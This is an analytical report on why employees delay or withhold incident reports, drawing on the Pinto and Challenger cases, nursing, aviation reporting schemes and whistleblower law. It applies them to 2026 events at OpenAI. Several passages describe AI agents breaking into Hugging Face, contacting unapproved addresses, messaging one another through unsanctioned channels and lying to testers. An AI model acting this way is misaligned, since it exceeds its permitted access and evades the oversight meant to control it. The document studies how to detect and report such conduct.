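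Oweidat and colleagues used a cross-sectional survey, which asked each nurse only once. It can't show whether knowledge leads to reporting, because nurses who file reports learn where the form is by filing them. It also can't show that fear stopped anyone from reporting, because the researchers compared nurses by characteristics such as education, experience and type of hospital, and didn't test whether the more frightened ones reported less. A third of the nurses had filed a report in the previous month, but the researchers didn't count how many incidents they had seen.

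### How Ford's recall coordinator overlooked the Pinto

Experts can know the rules well and still miss a danger. Dennis Gioia, later a professor of management, was Ford's recall coordinator in the early 1970s, when the company began to receive reports of fires in the Pinto. The small car's fuel tank could rupture in a rear-end collision. Gioia took part in the decisions not to recall the car, and in *Pinto Fires and Personal Ethics* (1992) he tried to work out why. He cared about the public when he joined Ford. As a student, he had thought that businesses disdained their responsibilities to society, and he wanted that to change.

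His explanation is that he was following a script, a mental outline of a familiar situation that helps a person understand events and choose what to do. It worked roughly like this:

1. The job taught him what a recall case looked like. He was handling about a hundred recall campaigns, so he learned to look for problems that happened often or had a traceable cause, such as a part that kept breaking.
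2. The first reports of Pinto fires had neither feature. There were only a few, and no part had obviously failed.
3. He treated them as one more weak case. Later he saw a burnt-out Pinto, which disturbed him enough to raise the matter with colleagues, but they applied the usual criteria and voted against a recall.
4. Crash-test results then came to light within Ford, suggesting that the car might have a defect after all. The group still didn't recommend a recall.

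Gioia doubts that people always recognise a moral problem and then think about it, although most theories of ethical decision-making assume they do. By his own account, he never weighed the deaths against the cost of a recall, because his script contained no cue to ask the moral question.

This is one man's memory of events almost twenty years earlier, and it is more comfortable to admit missing a moral problem than not caring about it. But although Gioia thinks his actions were legal, he questions whether they were moral. There is also some independent reason to think the danger was hard to see. The legal scholar Gary Schwartz argued in *The Myth of the Ford Pinto Case* (1991) that the car's overall death rate was about average for small cars of its time, although it did worse on fires after rear-end collisions. Ford recalled the Pinto in 1978, after Gioia had left.

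### How NASA came to accept damaged seals

The space shuttle Challenger broke apart after launch in January 1986, killing all seven people on board, because rubber seals called O-rings failed in one of its booster rockets. Engineers had known since 1981 that hot gas could damage the seals. In *The Challenger Launch Decision* (1996), the sociologist Diane Vaughan concluded that the accident resulted from a mistake. She attributed it to the normalisation of deviance, in which people come to treat a repeated anomaly as acceptable because nothing bad has followed. She had set out to study misconduct. The official inquiry had blamed production pressure and broken rules, and many people had concluded that managers knowingly risked lives.

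The process was a cycle:

1. A shuttle came back with damage that the engineers hadn't expected.
2. They formally recorded it as a possible danger.
3. They reviewed the evidence, and often found a cause or made a repair.
4. They officially accepted the remaining risk.
5. The shuttle flew again. If it returned safely, the decision looked right.

When the next anomaly appeared, engineers compared it with what they had accepted last time, not with the original design, which had allowed no damage. Each decision moved the standard slightly, and nobody checked how far it had moved in total. Columbia Magazine's *How the Challenger Disaster Became a Case Study* gives the example of a heat-resistant putty that engineers used as an extra sealant. Because the shuttle kept returning, NASA came to see the O-ring problem as an acceptable risk.

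The evidence was also easy to discount. A flight with serious damage might be followed by one with little or none, which suggested a repair had worked. Some damage happened under such unusual conditions that engineers didn't expect to see it again. Other damage became so common that it seemed to show the machine was working as predicted.

Normalisation explains the years before the accident better than the night before it, when some engineers had already recognised that cold weather was dangerous and argued against launching. They failed because they lacked the data to persuade the managers, who had got used to flying with damaged seals.

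### Would this happen in an AI lab?

Both cases concern people who handled reports rather than people who failed to make them. NASA's engineers recorded the anomalies, and Gioia's job was to receive reports from the field. The closest counterparts in the 2026 incidents are the OpenAI responders who let the hacking test continue on June 27. If those responders took the agents' probing as a sign that the test was working, they were following a script much as Gioia did.

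Normalisation could still spread from the people who receive reports to the people who make them. Suppose a security team closes ten reports of stray web requests without doing anything. The researchers who sent them will reasonably infer that a stray web request isn't an incident, and nobody will report the eleventh, even though the written rule still requires it.

Scripts probably affect an AI researcher differently than they affected Gioia, whose script led him to set the fires aside. A researcher studies strange behaviour for a living, so when an agent does something odd she may save the log, show it to her colleagues and start planning a paper. Many people then hear about the event, but as a finding. A manager who saw them discussing it might think the team had an excellent reporting culture, even though nobody had told the security lead.

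The comparison with NASA fits behaviour that recurs from one model to the next better than behaviour that is completely new, because staff have no earlier case of new behaviour to get used to. The shuttle used the same kind of seal on each flight, so a safe return was at least some evidence about the next launch. A lab may replace its model within months, and the newer model could do much more with the same gap in a sandbox, so the fact that the previous model did the same thing is a poor reason to ignore it. A lab may also drift into accepting risks faster than NASA did, and leave less evidence of the drift. Vaughan could reconstruct the process at NASA because engineers had to accept each risk in writing, whereas a researcher who dismisses a log line leaves no record of that decision.

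A lab could rely less on judgement if it defined incidents by the limits an agent crosses instead of by how strange or dangerous its behaviour looks. A researcher can't tell from one log line whether a model has materially increased the risk of a catastrophe, but she can check whether it contacted an address outside the approved list. In an experiment about lying, she would record the agent's lies to its testers as data and report an incident only if it crossed a limit, such as by contacting an outside server.

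This rule would not cover dangerous behaviour that breaks no written limit, such as agents leaving one another messages on a server they have permission to use. The lab would also need to tell staff to report other worrying behaviour, and staff would still have to judge what counts as worrying.

### What courses change

Courses reliably improve what people know and say, but the evidence that they increase reporting is much weaker. Jansma, Zwart and colleagues gave a two-day safety course to 33 Dutch registrars, doctors training in a specialty (*Do specialty registrars change their attitudes, intentions and behaviour towards reporting incidents*, 2010). Jansma then led the controlled study of Dutch hospital doctors described earlier, which compared 44 trained doctors with 32 at another hospital (*Effects on incident reporting after educating residents in patient safety*). Walsh, Eggins and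 colleagues reviewed 11 trials of courses for professionals, such as teachers and nurses, who may have to report suspected child abuse (*Child protection training for professionals to improve reporting of child abuse*, 2022).

Walsh and colleagues express effects as standardised mean differences (SMDs):

SMD = (average of trained group − average of untrained group) ÷ standard deviation

If scores follow a normal curve, an SMD of 1.06 means that the average trained person scored higher than about 86% of untrained people.

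| Outcome | Jansma and colleagues | *Effects on incident reporting after educating residents in patient safety* | Walsh and colleagues |
|---|---|---|---|
| Knowledge of what to do | Not measured | 60% before, 86% after | SMD 1.06 (one trial, 744 people) |
| Judging example cases | 27% would report a wrongly set drug pump before, 79% six months after | Improved | SMD 1.81 (two trials, 87 people) |
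| Intention to report within six months | 70% before, 94% six months after | High before, no significant change | No result |
| People who said they had reported | 13 before, 14 six months after | No significant change | No result |
| Number of reports | Not measured | 19 before, 44 after, from all the hospital's trainees | SMD 0.81, from participants' own accounts (one trial, 42 people) |
| Speed of reporting | Not measured | Not measured | Not measured |

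The registrars' results don't clearly show that good intentions fail to produce reports, because the course may have persuaded some registrars to report incidents when their workplace had no system for it. Ten of the 33 were training as general practitioners, and most Dutch general practices had no incident reporting system at the time. The study also had no control group and was too small to detect a modest change in behaviour.

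The controlled study is more encouraging. Reports from trainee doctors at the hospital that ran the course more than doubled over eight months, while those at the comparison hospital fell from ten to seven. But the extra reports from course participants came from people who had reported before. Doctors who hadn't taken the course also reported more. They may have learned from trained colleagues, or the hospital's growing attention to safety may have influenced everyone, which the researchers couldn't rule out because they didn't assign doctors to the course at random. Knowledge, skills, attitudes and intentions each failed to predict whether a doctor reported.

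During the course, each participant also received ten pocket-sized cards for noting incidents at work. Thirty-six of them filled in 165 cards, almost four times the number of reports that all the hospital's trainees filed in eight months. These doctors could recognise incidents. With the cards, they had a short form in their pocket and a teacher who expected to see it. Some may have noted trivial events just to finish the exercise. Even so, the result suggests that a prompt and an easy form can increase reporting more than another lecture on why it matters.

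The trials on child abuse have the same gap between knowledge and behaviour. None used official records to count the reports that participants made, and Walsh and colleagues rated the certainty of the evidence as low or very low. *Educating early childhood care and education providers to improve knowledge and attitudes*, a randomised trial of an online course, lists in its title two outcomes that are much easier to measure than reports. No trial in the review measured unwanted effects such as unfounded reports, which is a serious omission in child protection because a false report can harm a family. A false alarm in an AI lab usually takes up some engineering time, so a lab can more easily tolerate a course that makes people report too much.

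None of this research measured how quickly people report incidents, which should matter most to a lab with a three-week reporting gap. An employee could file twice as many reports and still file each one three weeks late.

### Lists, decision aids and drills

A list of reportable events saves staff from having to judge how serious each one is. The European Union issued one for civil aviation in 2015, with separate sections for areas such as flight operations, maintenance and air traffic services. An AI lab's list might include these:

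- An agent contacts an address outside its approved list, even if nothing happens.
- An agent uses a password or key that nobody gave it.
- Agents exchange messages through a channel that nobody set up for them.
- A monitor stops working during a test.

The list should also say what staff needn't report, such as an agent that asks for extra access and stops when the system refuses. OpenAI's promised definition of what staff must escalate could take this form. Little controlled evidence shows that such lists increase or speed up reporting, and the phishing experts at DNV show the main risk, which is that people who learn a few examples very well may assume that nothing else counts. A lab would have to add new kinds of behaviour soon after they appear, and should explain why each example is on the list so that staff can recognise similar events.

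A decision aid puts the question in front of people while they work. The tool that displays an agent's logs could highlight an unapproved address and ask whether the test allowed the connection, with a button to send the entry to the security team if the answer is "no" or "not sure". Some evidence from health care suggests that similar changes, such as prompts in patients' notes, improve how staff document suspected child abuse. Better documentation doesn't necessarily lead to more reports, but a prompt would at least help a researcher who knows the rule but is preoccupied with a failed task.

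The best evidence on drills, including some on reporting speed, comes from phishing. In *Phishing in Organizations* (2022), Daniele Lain, Kari Kostiainen and Srdjan Čapkun sent simulated phishing emails to more than 14,000 employees of a large company over 15 months. Showing a training page to people who had fallen for an email didn't make them more resistant to later ones. But employees with a reporting button flagged suspicious emails quickly enough for the company to spot new attacks early, and they kept doing so throughout the study. This was probably more because they had the button and phishing was already a familiar category than because of the training.

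An AI lab can't copy this directly, because its incidents vary more than phishing emails do. If every drill involves an agent fetching a web page, staff will learn to report only that kind of incident, so the lab would need to change the scenario each time. The fake breaches a lab could plant to measure reporting would also give staff practice, with the same risk to trust.

### When training won't help

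Training can't teach people to apply a distinction that isn't in the rule. Some of the nurses in Smit and Peddle's review had no criteria for judging how severe an error was. Some senior nurses also told colleagues that an error didn't need reporting, so a new nurse could hear advice on her ward that contradicted her training.

A lab can check its rule before it trains anyone. It could ask two members of the security team to sort the same 20 log excerpts into incidents and non-incidents, without talking to each other. Cohen's kappa measures how far they agree beyond what chance would produce:

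κ = (observed agreement − chance agreement) ÷ (1 − chance agreement)

Suppose two people who own the rule each flag ten of 20 excerpts, and their decisions match on 14. Their observed agreement is 70%, but chance alone would give 50%, so kappa is only 0.4. If they disagree this much, the researchers the team plans to train can't be expected to do better. The team should discuss the six excerpts it disagreed on and rewrite the rule.

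Training also won't do much for someone who is afraid or embarrassed to report, like the nurse in Lampung, or who would rather not know that the rule applies. But a company shouldn't assume fear is the cause just because a course has failed. It could interview the people who passed the course and still reported nothing, starting by asking what happened the last time a colleague reported something.

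## How much do fear and futility delay reports, and what reduces them?

Nobody has measured how many days fear or futility adds to an incident report. Researchers have studied for decades why employees keep quiet, but they nearly always ask whether people speak up rather than when. They distinguish three worries: that the company will punish the employee, that bosses and colleagues will quietly think less of her, and that nobody will act on what she reports. A remedy for one of these can fail to reduce the other two.

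### What people worry about

Elizabeth Morrison and Frances Milliken, two management researchers, wanted to explain why whole organisations keep bad news from the top, when not all of their employees can be timid. In *Organizational Silence* (2000) they argued that it happens roughly like this:

1. Senior managers dislike criticism. Many also assume that employees are out for themselves, that management knows best, and that disagreement is unhealthy.
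2. They therefore keep decisions to themselves, give staff few ways to send criticism upwards, and react badly when it arrives.
3. Employees compare notes about what happened to people who spoke up. They come to share a belief that it is dangerous, or not worth the effort.
4. Managers hear no complaints and take this as a sign that all is well.

The article proposes a theory based on earlier research and has no new data. If the theory is right, a researcher at an AI lab can become convinced that reporting is dangerous or pointless without having reported anything.

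Milliken, Morrison and Patricia Hewlin then interviewed 40 employees from industries such as consulting and finance for *An Exploratory Study of Employee Silence* (2003). 85% recalled feeling unable to raise an important issue with a boss at least once. The most common reason, which about 30% gave, was fear of looking like a troublemaker or a complainer. About a quarter thought speaking up would be futile, and slightly fewer feared retaliation. With only 40 people, these differences are too small to rank the three worries. But the answers suggest that even if a company ruled out retaliation completely, many employees would still keep quiet.

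James Detert, Ethan Burris and David Harrison reported a similar finding about everyday problems in *Debunking Four Myths About Employee Silence* (2010). More than a quarter of the people they surveyed had withheld suggestions to avoid wasting their time, rather than out of fear of the consequences.

### How reluctance becomes delay

Detert and Edmondson, whose study of drug errors came up earlier, looked at the rules people follow about speaking up without ever having tested them. For *Implicit Voice Theories* (2011) they ran four studies, starting with interviews at a large high-technology company and moving on to surveys of other working adults. They found five common beliefs:

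- The boss will take criticism of a procedure personally, because he probably designed it or supports it.
- You need solid data or a solution before you raise a problem.
- You shouldn't go over your boss's head.
- You shouldn't embarrass your boss in front of other people.
- Speaking up will hurt your career.

People who held these beliefs more strongly kept quiet more often, even after the studies controlled for personality and for how the workplace treated people who spoke up. The studies measured silence, not delay, but several of the beliefs are reasons to wait. For example, a researcher who sees an odd web address in a log might spend three days confirming what the agent did, then hold the news until her manager is back from a trip, then wait for a chance to tell him privately, and she would probably call this being careful rather than afraid.

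Edmondson's *Psychological Safety and Learning Behavior in Work Teams* (1999) is weaker evidence on delay. She surveyed 51 teams at an American office-furniture manufacturer, observed and interviewed some of them, and asked people outside the teams to rate their work. Teams with more psychological safety, the shared belief that speaking up won't be held against you, were more likely to ask for help and discuss errors, and they tended to perform better. Because she surveyed each team only once, success may have made some of the teams feel safe. The study also measured openness within teams, and a team that discusses errors openly may still not report them to the security lead.

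A simple calculation shows how the worries differ and how waiting can come to look sensible. Suppose an employee values getting a problem fixed at B, and thinks a report has a chance p of achieving this. She thinks it has a chance q of bringing her trouble that would cost her L, and the effort of filing it costs e. The report is worth this much to her:

value of reporting = pB − qL − e

Suppose a fix is worth B = 100 to an employee, getting into trouble would set her back L = 200, and the effort of reporting counts for e = 5. If she sees a 30% chance of a fix and a 10% chance of trouble, reporting now is worth 30 − 20 − 5 = 5, so she should report. But if two weeks of collecting evidence would raise the chance of a fix to 45%, reporting later is worth 45 − 20 − 5 = 20, so she waits. A promise not to punish anyone who reports within ten days raises the value of reporting now to 30 − 0 − 5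 = 25, which is more than she would get by waiting. The same promise gives no reason to report to a colleague who puts the chance of a fix at 5%, because even without the risk of punishment, reporting is worth 5 − 0 − 5 = 0 to him.

Nobody does this calculation with actual numbers, and the employee's version leaves out the harm an agent could do to others during those two weeks. Still, it suggests that fear often delays reports, while futility is more likely to prevent them. Someone who thinks a report is pointless today has little reason to send it next month unless something changes her mind.

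Beri and Baker's study of 30 whistleblowers, cited earlier, is among the few to have examined timing. At least 67% of the whistleblowers first told someone, inside or outside the organisation, within a year of discovering the wrongdoing. We can learn little from this about a three-week reporting gap, because the wrongdoing was usually a continuing practice such as fraud, and a year would be far too long to leave a sandbox flaw unreported.

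### The warnings OpenAI executives set aside

Months before OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face, two employees emailed top executives to warn that the company wasn't properly monitoring its newest models during tests. Executives replied that the tests had to move as fast as possible so the models could come out on time, according to *OpenAI Ignored Employees Who Warned It Wasn’t Doing Enough About Security* (Frenkel, Volz and Freedman, 2026). The two employees said the company added no security measures.

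The New York Times reporters saw the emails, so the exchange is fairly well established, but the employees are anonymous and nobody has published the emails in full. An OpenAI spokesman said that the company takes such concerns seriously and has internal channels for them, but also that it needs to move faster on security.

These employees warned people with the authority to act before the hazard led to an incident, so the executives were responsible for any delay after that. But the episode could have led other people to report later or less often. The two employees told Frenkel and colleagues that staff had raised concerns about testing for months, and that the company dismissed them or acted too slowly each time. According to AsiaOne's *OpenAI employees warned about operational security lapses for years, sources say* (2026), which relies on five people familiar with the matter, some staff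 were already raising concerns about security practices before ChatGPT came out in late 2022.

An employee who had watched all this would have reason to expect the same response to a note about agents using a message board. It isn't known whether the team that saw those agents in May had heard about the emails, so futility is only a possible explanation for anything that team failed to report. *OpenAI whistleblowers and 'a slew of cybersecurity incidents'* (Constantin, 2026) reports that 20 House Democrats wrote to OpenAI's chief executive on October 29, complaining that the company had left the warnings out of its reply to an earlier letter.

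OpenAI sometimes responded coldly to outsiders who reported security flaws. In July the security company Hacktron found a way into OpenAI's systems. Dane Stuckey, OpenAI's chief information security officer, wrote in a shared chat channel that it was "pretty sad" that Hacktron's researchers had gone to such lengths to prove it. He later apologised, and OpenAI paid them $6,500. Unlike Hacktron's researchers, an employee may depend on Stuckey for promotion. If she saw his message, she might reasonably take time to be very sure of her facts before reporting anything herself.

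### The October dismissals

The three safety researchers OpenAI dismissed around October 1 were Tomek Korbak, Mikita Balesni and Jasmine Wang. Korbak and Balesni had worked on the Hugging Face investigation, and Korbak was OpenAI's main technical contact for the outside researchers from METR.

*The signal chats that cost OpenAI researchers their jobs*, a Wall Street Journal article in the Hindustan Times, reports that OpenAI opened a leak investigation after The Information, a news site, published a story on September 1 about the design of OpenAI's latest model. Security staff asked three researchers to unlock their personal phones, and found that some of them had turned on disappearing messages in chats with Ryan Greenblatt, an outside safety researcher. OpenAI dismissed all three a week later. Greenblatt and the three researchers deny leaking anything to the site.

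| Question | OpenAI's account | The researchers' account |
|---|---|---|
| Why did OpenAI dismiss them? | They broke clear policies on sensitive information, more than once | The stated reasons were a pretext, and the real ones were their safety concerns or their work with outside groups |
| Did they share secrets? | It found a serious breach of trust but has not published the details | They never shared confidential information outside the company |
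| What about the Signal chats? | Signal was not an approved channel, but this was not the only reason | Disappearing messages are a basic security precaution |
| What about Wang's access to an executive's email? | The access itself was not a problem | She had asked IT to remove it, then opened a sensitive email by mistake and told the executive within minutes |
| What will colleagues conclude? | The company encourages debate and does not dismiss people for raising concerns | Colleagues are now afraid to raise concerns or talk to outside groups |

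Neither account is complete. *Controversy swirls at OpenAI over 'abrupt' firing of safety team members* (Forlini, 2026) reports that OpenAI told Fortune it had found a pattern of misconduct. OpenAI did not link the dismissals to contact with METR. Korbak says that his contact with METR was the only reason anyone gave him, and that nobody put it in writing. KJZZ's *Fired OpenAI employees question the company's commitment to safety* reports that the company told NPR the misconduct went beyond work with an outside evaluator. An employer can have good reasons for not publishing a personnel file, but outsiders can't check a finding they haven't seen. Korbak, Balesni and Wang also have an interest in the explanation that reflects best on them.

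Future incident reports depend more on what colleagues believe than on which side is right. In *OpenAI cannot make AI safe on its own*, a letter to OpenAI's safety committees, Korbak, Wang and Balesni warn that if conduct that was normal last month is now grounds for dismissal, "everyone at OpenAI is left guessing where the line is." This seems right even if OpenAI's decision was fair. People who don't know what could get them dismissed will probably be very cautious, and some will avoid things the company wants them to do.

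The letter and the later interviews are poor evidence of how many people the dismissals have affected. The three dismissed researchers say colleagues have told them they're afraid, but nobody has surveyed those colleagues. The case also concerns sharing information with outsiders, so an employee who read about it could stop using Signal but keep telling the security team about odd log entries.

If Wang's account is accurate, she admitted a mistake within minutes and then lost her job over the same matter, which would be more worrying for internal reports. In a statement reproduced in Financial Express' *OpenAI defends firing three safety researchers after ‘significant breach of trust’*, OpenAI promises to be "extremely forgiving of our team making good-faith mistakes." Employees cannot tell whether the company failed to forgive Wang's mistake or knew something more.

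### When staff changed a decision

OpenAI's staff sometimes speak up, and executives sometimes respond. At a meeting in May, employees pressed the company's head of global affairs about its links to Leading the Future, a political fund to which OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, and his wife had given $25 million. Transformer's *OpenAI isn’t being consistently candid about Leading the Future* describes the meeting as tense. On June 1 the company published a post distancing itself from the fund, and several employees welcomed it under their own names.

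By October, Brockman had told staff he had no plans to give a second $25 million (Stan, 2026, *Greg Brockman backs out of a second $25m donation*). *How employees forced OpenAI's president to back down* (Lovely, 2026) draws on internal Slack messages and credits the staff with the change.

This is good evidence that dissent at OpenAI can succeed, but objecting in this case was in some ways easier than reporting an incident. Many employees objected together, so no one person stood out as a complainer. They also wanted the company to change its politics, which wouldn't have delayed a model, whereas the two who asked for better monitoring wanted something that could have delayed a release.

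A better counter-example comes from late September, when OpenAI decided not to release GPT-6.1 Astra. Frenkel and colleagues report that it did so because of security concerns its researchers had raised. The decision presumably cost a lot of money. But the Hugging Face incident had already made the danger obvious, and several governments were pressuring the company. An employee who raises a minor concern when there is no recent incident or outside pressure can't count on the same response.

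### How aviation made early reports safer

In December 1974 a TWA airliner hit a ridge near Washington's Dulles airport, killing all 92 people on board. About six weeks earlier, a United Airlines crew had misunderstood the same approach and narrowly missed the same ridge. United warned its own pilots, but the warning didn't reach TWA's.

The Federal Aviation Administration (FAA), which regulates American aviation, set up a reporting programme the following year. Pilots were reluctant to confess to the body that could suspend their licences, so in 1976 NASA, the space agency, took over the reports. Its Aviation Safety Reporting System works like this:

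1. A pilot, controller, mechanic or other aviation worker sends a report to NASA, which has no power to punish them.
2. NASA's analysts read it. They may phone the reporter for details while they still have the name.
3. They remove the name and other identifying details, and send back a dated slip as proof that the person reported.
4. They add the anonymous version to a public database and alert the authorities to urgent hazards.
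5. If the FAA later finds that the reporter broke a rule, the reporter can produce the slip and avoid a fine or suspension.

This relief waives the penalty, but the FAA still records the violation. Reporters qualify only if they file within ten days of the violation, or of when they became aware of it or should have. They don't qualify if they broke the rule deliberately, if the event involved a crime, an accident or a lack of competence, or if the FAA has found them in violation in the previous five years.

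The ten-day limit makes this one of the few schemes that reward speed as well as honesty. Someone who waits a month to collect better evidence loses the protection. The words "should have" also make it harder to extend the deadline by not checking for problems, which would matter in a lab where researchers can leave alerts about their own tests unread.

The scheme receives roughly 100,000 reports a year, but nobody seems to have compared how fast reports arrive with and without the deadline. Some pilots probably file because they think a controller saw their mistake and will report it anyway. Those reports are still useful, but they don't show that the scheme leads people to reveal errors nobody else had noticed.

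In 2001 Denmark's parliament passed a law that required aviation staff to report certain events, kept their reports confidential and protected them from punishment. Reports from Danish air traffic controllers rose from about 15 a year to more than 900 in the first year. According to *A Roadmap to a Just Culture* (Global Aviation Information Network, 2004), staff had to report within 72 hours, and the protection did not cover accidents, deliberate sabotage or negligence caused by drugs or alcohol. Anyone who breached confidentiality could be penalized.

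The danger in Danish skies can't have risen 60-fold in a year, so controllers must have been keeping many incidents to themselves or treating them as not worth reporting. The figure doesn't show how much of the change came from protection, because the law also created a duty to report. That duty may also have made reporting socially easier, since colleagues have less reason to call a controller a troublemaker for following a rule that applies to everyone. The rise in reports also doesn't show whether they arrived sooner.

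An AI lab would have trouble copying NASA's role as an independent receiver of reports. Removing a pilot's name usually hides who wrote a report because there are hundreds of thousands of pilots, but if only four people worked on a test at a lab, their manager can guess. The receiver would also need to be outside the company to be independent, and OpenAI's disputes over what METR could see show how reluctant a lab may be to share details of its models with outsiders. A lab could still send reports to a team with no say over pay or promotion, and publish a promise not to discipline anyone for a mistake they report themselves within, say, three days. Staff would have to trust the company to keep that promise, since no regulator would enforce it.

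### Where to draw the line

Any promise not to punish people raises the objection that it will protect careless employees. A just culture is meant to address this by defining in advance which conduct will be punished. David Marx, an engineer and lawyer who helped bring the idea into American hospitals, proposed that managers console employees who make honest errors, coach those who have drifted into risky habits, and punish those who are reckless.

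A researcher who mistypes an address in the sandbox settings has made an error. One who always skips the second check because everyone else does has a risky habit. One who knows an agent has been getting out of the sandbox and turns off the monitor so that the run can finish is reckless. For cases in between, the psychologist James Reason suggested asking whether an equally skilled person in the same position would probably have done the same. If so, blaming the individual achieves little.

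The aviation schemes limit immunity more than its critics sometimes assume. Filing a report with NASA doesn't excuse a deliberate violation, and the FAA can still act on evidence it gets elsewhere. The weakness is that someone must decide what was deliberate, and in a company that person is often a manager with an interest in the answer. An employee may know the rule and still doubt that her boss will apply it fairly. Seeing a colleague fired without explanation would strengthen that doubt, even if the firing had nothing to do with reporting.

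Declaring a just culture may also change little by itself. In *An Assessment of the Impact of Just Culture on Quality and Safety in US Hospitals*, Marc Edwards (2018) found that hospitals had widely adopted the approach but showed little sign of having got rid of blame. Staff presumably judge the policy by how colleagues are treated after making mistakes.

Anonymity carries a different risk, because investigators can't ask an unknown person follow-up questions. NASA handles this well for past events with a confidential scheme in which analysts can phone the reporter before they remove the name. This works less well if an AI agent is still running outside the lab's control. Responders need to know who saw it, which run it came from and what has changed since, and they may have new questions an hour later. A lab would do better to ask for named reports of anything still happening and keep the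 confidential route for past mistakes and complaints about managers.

### Answering people who report

Protection doesn't help someone who thinks that nobody reads the reports. The obvious remedy is to reply, and there is some evidence for it. *Evaluation of an intervention aimed at improving voluntary incident reporting in hospitals* (Sue Evans and colleagues, 2007) studied some wards and emergency departments in South Australia where staff were given training, more ways to report and better feedback. Reports increased compared with similar units that carried on as before. Since staff got everything at once, the study can't show how much of the increase was due to feedback.

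Replies take little effort and can reach more people than the one who reported. NASA publishes a monthly newsletter, *Callback*, with lessons from recent reports, so pilots who have never filed one can see that reports are used. A lab could circulate a short internal list each month of what staff reported, what the security team changed, and which reports turned out to be harmless.

But a reply can also confirm that reporting is futile. OpenAI's executives told the two employees who wanted better monitoring that the tests had to go ahead. If a company decides not to act, it should at least explain why the risk is acceptable and who decided that. The employee can then challenge the reasoning, and she may learn that she had misjudged the danger. If she is told only "We need to ship on time", she learns that her next warning will probably get the same response.

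### Laws against retaliation

California's SB 53 protects certain disclosures by staff who handle critical safety risks, and it helps those staff in court if the company retaliates. An employee must show that her disclosure probably contributed to the company's action against her. The company must then prove, by clear and convincing evidence, that it would have done the same anyway for legitimate reasons.

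Retaliation is hard to prove. *Congress Can Get AI Whistleblower Protection Right On Its First Try* (Sayidali, Ganz and Koch, 2026) describes a senior OpenAI safety executive who lost her job in January, within weeks of objecting to a product launch. The company said she lost it because she had discriminated against a male employee, and that her objections played no part. She denies the discrimination. The article is advocacy, but its point about proof is sound, because anyone who works at a company for long enough will have done something the company could later cite as a reason for dismissal.

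The older California law, section 1102.5 of the Labor Code, covers far more employees. LawAI's *How to design AI whistleblower legislation* explains that it protects people who report a violation of any law or regulation, either to the government or inside the company. But a model can be dangerous without anyone having broken a law, and section 1102.5 does not protect people who report such dangers. Federal trade-secret law gives immunity only for telling an official or a lawyer in confidence about a suspected violation, so an employee who shared secrets with an outside safety group would not qualify, even if her motives were good.

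A federal bill, the AI Whistleblower Protection Act, would go further. According to Legal 500's *Congress Weighs Federal AI Whistleblower Protections For Tech Industry Insiders* (2026), it would cover current and former employees and contractors who report security vulnerabilities, breaches of federal law, or a company's failure to respond properly to a specific danger that AI poses. The last category might cover someone whose warning an executive had set aside. Senator Chuck Grassley introduced the bill in May 2025 and tried to pass it in the Senate without a recorded vote in late September 2026, but it was still pending in early November.

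There is no good evidence that any of these laws speeds up internal reporting. They work mainly by letting people sue after retaliation, which may not reassure a researcher who is deciding whether to report. They also can't do much about subtle social consequences, such as a team no longer inviting someone to lunch or a manager no longer giving her interesting projects. The strongest argument for them is probably that they discourage the worst retaliation, including the kind of firing that everyone else remembers.

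### Paying people to report

The US Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC), which regulates financial markets, pays some whistleblowers 10% to 30% of the penalty that results from their information. Beri and Baker want a similar programme for AI, with a higher percentage if the penalties are too small to make up for a lost career.

Their own cases are more direct evidence for protecting whistleblowers than for paying them. They drew 30 cases at random from two public lists of notable whistleblowers and spent 90 minutes to three hours on most of them. At least 87% of the whistleblowers seemed to have a moral motive, and only 27% seemed to have a financial one. But only four of the 30 used a legal process that could have paid them, so the 27% figure is low partly because money was rarely on offer.

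The cases also don't show which worry deters people most. Among the cases where Beri and Baker could judge, fear of retaliation was present in 13 of 18, social costs were a deterrent in 14 of 21, and doubt that anyone would act was a deterrent in 12 of 17. All three shares are about 70%, and the sample includes only people who spoke up despite their worries.

Better evidence for rewards comes from studies that compare stronger and weaker incentives. *Cash-for-Information Whistleblower Programs* (Dey, Heese and Pérez-Cavazos, 2021) examines what happened after US court rulings raised the expected reward for exposing fraud against the government. Whistleblowers filed more lawsuits, and the government joined a larger share of them, which suggests that the extra claims weren't mostly baseless. A regulator still needs staff to sort through the tips. The SEC received about 25,000 in its 2024 financial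 year and paid rewards to 47 people.

Rewards can speed up or delay reports, depending on the rules. An employee who gets a percentage of the penalty has some reason to wait while the violation grows. The law on fraud against the government counteracts this by generally letting only the first person to file a claim pursue it, so anyone who waits risks losing the reward to a colleague. The SEC can also reduce an award if the whistleblower delayed unreasonably.

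The more serious objection is that a reward from a regulator encourages people to report outside the company. For an AI incident this could be slower, since the company's security lead can close a hole in a sandbox today and a government office can't. The SEC has tried to remove this conflict by treating an employee who reports internally, and then to the SEC within 120 days, as if she had reported to the SEC on the day she first told the company. Most of the insiders it has paid had raised the matter internally first. In Beri and Baker's cases, half of the first reports were internal but at least 83% of the last ones were external, which suggests that people often report outside because reporting internally didn't work.

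Rewards would also need to be much larger for AI. SB 53 offers none, but if it paid a whistleblower 30% of its maximum penalty of $1 million, that would be $300,000. According to Sayidali and colleagues, Daniel Kokotajlo, a departing OpenAI researcher, risked nearly $2 million in shares in 2024 when he refused to sign a lifelong promise not to criticise the company. Most incidents, such as an agent fetching one web page, break no law, so there would be no penalty to share. A lab could pay staff a small bonus for useful reports, but it would have to avoid rewarding people for finding flaws they had introduced themselves.

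## Does loyalty delay reports, and can it be redirected?

An employee who is sure she won't be punished may still keep quiet about an incident if reporting it would get a friend into trouble. Promises of immunity often don't solve this problem because they protect the person who reports, not the colleague who made the mistake. No study has measured loyalty and reporting time in an AI lab. Research elsewhere suggests that loyalty can keep people quiet or make them speak up, depending partly on whom or what they are loyal to.

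### Loyal to whom?

Suppose the researcher with the odd web address knows who set up the sandbox. Each of four kinds of loyalty would probably lead her to act differently, and each could leave traces in the company's records.

| She is loyal to | What she would probably do | What the records might show |
|---|---|---|
| A colleague | Keep quiet about his mistakes but report a stranger's | Late reports mostly concern people the reporter works with closely |
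| Her team | Tell the team and help to fix the settings, but not tell the security lead | A repair dated weeks before the report |
| The company | Tell the security lead quickly, but resist telling outsiders | A short reporting gap and a long wait before external notification |
| The mission | Report at once if she thinks the mission is safety, or wait if she thinks a delay would help a more careless rival | Late reports cluster before launches |

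These are predictions, and other causes can produce the same evidence. Loyalty to the company would explain OpenAI's delay in telling Australia about the Medicare intrusion, but a long queue of investigations would explain it just as well.

### Essays about fairness and loyalty

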